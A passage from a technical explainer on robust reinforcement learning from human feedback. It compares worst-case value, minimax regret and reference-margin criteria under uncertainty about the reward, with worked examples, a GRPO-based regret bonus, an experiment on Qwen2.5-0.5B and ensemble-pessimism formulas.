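$$\hat R\cdot(\pi-\pi_0)-\beta\sqrt{(\pi-\pi_0)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\pi-\pi_0)} .$$

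This is the worst-case margin over the initial policy when the true rewards may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the estimates. In a simulation with three responses and a uniform initial policy, ignoring the variances of the estimates led to a policy worse than the initial one 39% of the time, and accounting for them reduced this to 0.15%. In experiments with language models, the variance-aware version gave more consistent results across 80 training runs. This consistency makes a bad outcome less likely, but it does not show that average quality improved.

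### When the reference is a demonstrator

The reference policy is most like a demonstrator when it is a model trained to imitate people. In the summarization experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the reference policy had learned from human-written summaries. A worst-case margin over that policy is therefore approximately a margin over the people who wrote the summaries, and the apprentice falls back on their style when the reward is uncertain.

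In apprenticeship learning, however, the demonstrations usually also narrow down the reward set. In language model training, the comparisons do this instead. A comparison between two bad responses is informative even if nobody would want to imitate either. A poor reference still removes the offset, but the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference is then weak.

The analogy is also weaker for a reference vector such as Zhu and colleagues' v. There may be no policy that matches the vector, as with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' training totals, so the best worst-case margin may be negative.

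A reference model is easier to use than a human demonstrator in one respect, because the developer can sample from it on any prompt. This makes its reward under each candidate function easy to estimate and gives the apprentice an unlimited supply of demonstrations.

### Worst-case value and regret for one prompt

Wang and colleagues compare absolute maximin with minimax regret under the same uncertainty about the reward. They call the first distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and the second distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO). Both allow a probability distribution over reward functions, but a policy's expected return depends only on the average reward of each response. If the language model's response probabilities can vary independently across prompts, the problem also splits into one problem per prompt.

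Suppose a prompt has n possible responses with learned rewards r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ. The true rewards may differ from these by amounts Δ₁, …, Δₙ whose absolute values sum to at most δ, the budget. Under DRO, the adversary does the most damage by spending the whole budget on lowering the reward of the most probable response. The worst-case value is therefore

$$\pi\cdot\hat r-\delta\max_i\pi_i .$$

For regret, it is enough to consider rivals that always give one response. If the rival always gives response i, the adversary spends the budget on raising that response's reward. This adds δ to the rival's return but only δπᵢ to the policy's return, so the largest regret is

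$$\max_i\bigl[\hat r_i-\pi\cdot\hat r+\delta(1-\pi_i)\bigr].$$

Minimax regret is hard to compute in many decision processes, but here the apprentice only has to check n rivals.

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2. Neither method gives the third response any probability. If p is the probability of the first response, the expected learned reward is 2 + p. The worst-case value is 3p when p is below 0.5 and 2 − p when it is above, so DRO chooses p = 0.5, with a worst-case value of 1.5. The regret is at most 3 − 3p compared with a policy that always gives the first response, and at most p compared with one that always gives the second. These bounds are equal at p = 0.75, so DRRO gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%, with a maximum regret of 0.75.

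DRO's even split has a maximum regret of 1.5, twice that of the DRRO policy. Its worst-case value is also 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the DRRO policy.

The same perturbations also give a worst-case margin over a reference policy:

$$(\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})\cdot\hat r-\delta\max_i|\pi_i-\pi_{\text{ref},i}| .$$

Suppose the reference assigns the three responses probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The table shows their probabilities under each criterion, in per cent, as the budget grows.

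| Budget | Worst-case value (DRO) | Worst-case margin over the reference | Worst-case regret (DRRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 50, 50, 0 | 60, 40, 0 | 75, 25, 0 |
| 4 | 50, 50, 0 | 20, 40, 40 | 62.5, 37.5, 0 |
| 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 20, 40, 40 | 40, 35, 25 |

With a small budget, all three pick the response with the highest learned reward. As the budget grows, DRO divides the probability evenly among more and more of the top responses. DRRO keeps giving more to responses with higher learned rewards, although it also approaches an even division in the limit, and the margin criterion is the only one of the three that returns to the reference.

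This limit matters for language models because almost every possible string of text is gibberish. A model that chose evenly among all responses would be useless, whereas a good reference model at least writes fluent text. As with reference points in robot planning, the comparison determines what happens when the reward provides very little information. In practice, training starts from a fluent model and samples only the model's own responses, so neither DRO nor DRRO gets close to this limit.

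### What makes worst-case value more cautious

Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's true return is at least as high as DRO's if the learned reward ranks every response correctly. This is because DRRO hedges less, and hedging has no benefit when the ranking is correct. If the learned rewards in the example are exactly right, DRRO's return is 2.75 and DRO's is 2.5, but always choosing the top-ranked response gives 3. If the true rewards are instead 2, 3 and 0, which the budget also allows, DRO's return is 2.5, DRRO's is 2.25, and always choosing the top-ranked response gives 2.

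The comparison also depends on the form of the budget. Suppose each reward can be wrong by up to 1 independently, with no limit on the total. In the worst case for value, the adversary lowers every reward by 1. This reduces every policy's return equally, so the uncertainty doesn't affect DRO's choice, and it always gives the first response. DRRO, now the more cautious method, still chooses 75% and 25%, because a separate limit on each reward has the same effect on regret as a total budget twice as large, as Wang and colleagues show.

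A limit on the total change restricts offsets, since shifting n rewards by 1 uses up n units of that limit. Wang and colleagues chose it mainly because the correction for a sampled response then depends only on that response's own probability, not on the probabilities of all the responses the model did not sample.

### Turning regret into a training bonus

The training algorithm builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Subtracting the average also removes any offset shared by all the rewards for a prompt.

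DRRO adds a bonus to the rewards before this step. The exact version gives the whole bonus δ to the response with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, which favors responses with high learned rewards and low probabilities. In the example, if the policy always gives the first response, this quantity is 1, 2 and 0 for the three responses. The second response therefore gets a bonus of 2, and training makes it more likely. When the policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%, both have a value of 1.5, so neither has priority for the bonus.

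A language model can produce too many responses to search them all for the largest value, so the algorithm uses only the sampled group. The "hard" version gives the bonus to one sampled response, while the "soft" version spreads it over the group. The probabilities of complete responses are tiny, so Wang and colleagues rescale them to sum to 1 within each group.

The budget can also grow with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because the reward model may become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives some support for this. In its experiments, estimated uncertainty generally rose during training when the learned reward diverged from that of a stronger reward model.

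### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 500 million parameters, on prompts from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned reward came from a model with 184 million parameters. A larger reward model, which never supplied rewards for training the policy, scored the results. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 pairs of responses.

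Each run had 300 updates, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest average improvement over the initial model, averaged over five random seeds. PPO is an older training method that uses a second network to estimate returns.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
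| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRRO was the only special method to beat GRPO, and only with the soft bonus and growing budget. The hard bonus, the most direct sampled version of the theory, did slightly worse than both GRPO and PPO. It still did much better than DRO, which supports the claim that optimizing worst-case value was too cautious here.

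If the held-out reward works like a Bradley–Terry reward, a response scoring 0.16 higher, the gap between DRRO and GRPO, would win about 54% of comparisons, and one scoring 0.64 higher, the gap between DRRO and DRO, would win about 65%. Wang and colleagues plot the variation between seeds but list the peaks without error ranges, so the smaller difference is less certain.

They repeated the comparison with two other learned rewards. When the learned reward agreed with the held-out model on only 73.6% of pairs, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more. When it agreed on 95.2%, the methods gave similar results. One would expect this if robust training helps mainly when the learned reward is wrong.

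### What the held-out reward can show

A held-out reward model gives the experiment a known standard. Researchers can use it to check whether training exploits errors in the learned reward that the held-out model does not share, and when the two begin to diverge.

Scores from the held-out model can't show that people would prefer the responses. The model was trained on the same family of human comparisons that supplied the prompts, so it may reward the same superficial features as the learned reward. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar concern about their own large evaluator, so they added a second judge, a language model not trained on the reward data.

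The held-out model in the DRRO experiment was also not fully independent of the training process. It labelled the 20,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune the learned reward, and it helped set the budget. For a first guess at the budget, they scored a pilot sample of responses with both reward models and took the total difference between the scores. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, this difference includes arbitrary offsets as well as errors.

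They then used the held-out model's scores on validation prompts to tune the remaining settings. For the soft version with a growing budget, they tried five growth rates and four degrees of softness. They chose the highest growth rate they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. DRO had a fixed budget, and they describe no comparable search for GRPO or PPO. Some of DRRO's advantage may therefore come from better tuning.

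The fixed budget of 40 for a group of 16 responses was also large. It allows an average error of 2.5 per response, about as much as the learned reward rose over all of training. A developer without a stronger reward model would have no obvious way to choose this number. The developer also couldn't tell when a run had reached its peak, because the learned reward keeps rising after true quality starts to fall.

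### Pessimism about each response

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, keep worst-case value but soften the worst case. They treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution, which an ensemble can approximate. An adversary may shift this distribution towards low rewards but pays for moving it, at a price β per unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

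$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The formula gives the ensemble's average score when β is very large and its lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. It therefore connects the main ways of combining an ensemble, and it suggests a value for the variance penalty, which developers otherwise tune by hand.

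Suppose eight reward models give a response 2 and two give it −2. The average is 1.2. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives about −1.6, which is close to the lowest score. The variance formula gives −4.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance formula can penalize too heavily in this way, but they still recommend it for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

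Their paper derives the formula but does not train policies with it, so it provides no evidence against DRRO's results. It also starts from a separate score distribution for each response, which discards information about which scores came from the same reward model. An apprentice needs that information to compute a margin or a regret. With the earlier models A and B, the separate distributions show that the short answer scores 4 or 2 and the long answer 1 or 3, but not that A scores the short answer 3 points higher and B scores the long one 1 point higher.

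The free offset for each prompt also remains a problem. If one ensemble member's scores for a prompt are all lower by 5, the formula gives that member more influence on every response to that prompt. Subtracting each member's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt before applying the formula would remove the offset.
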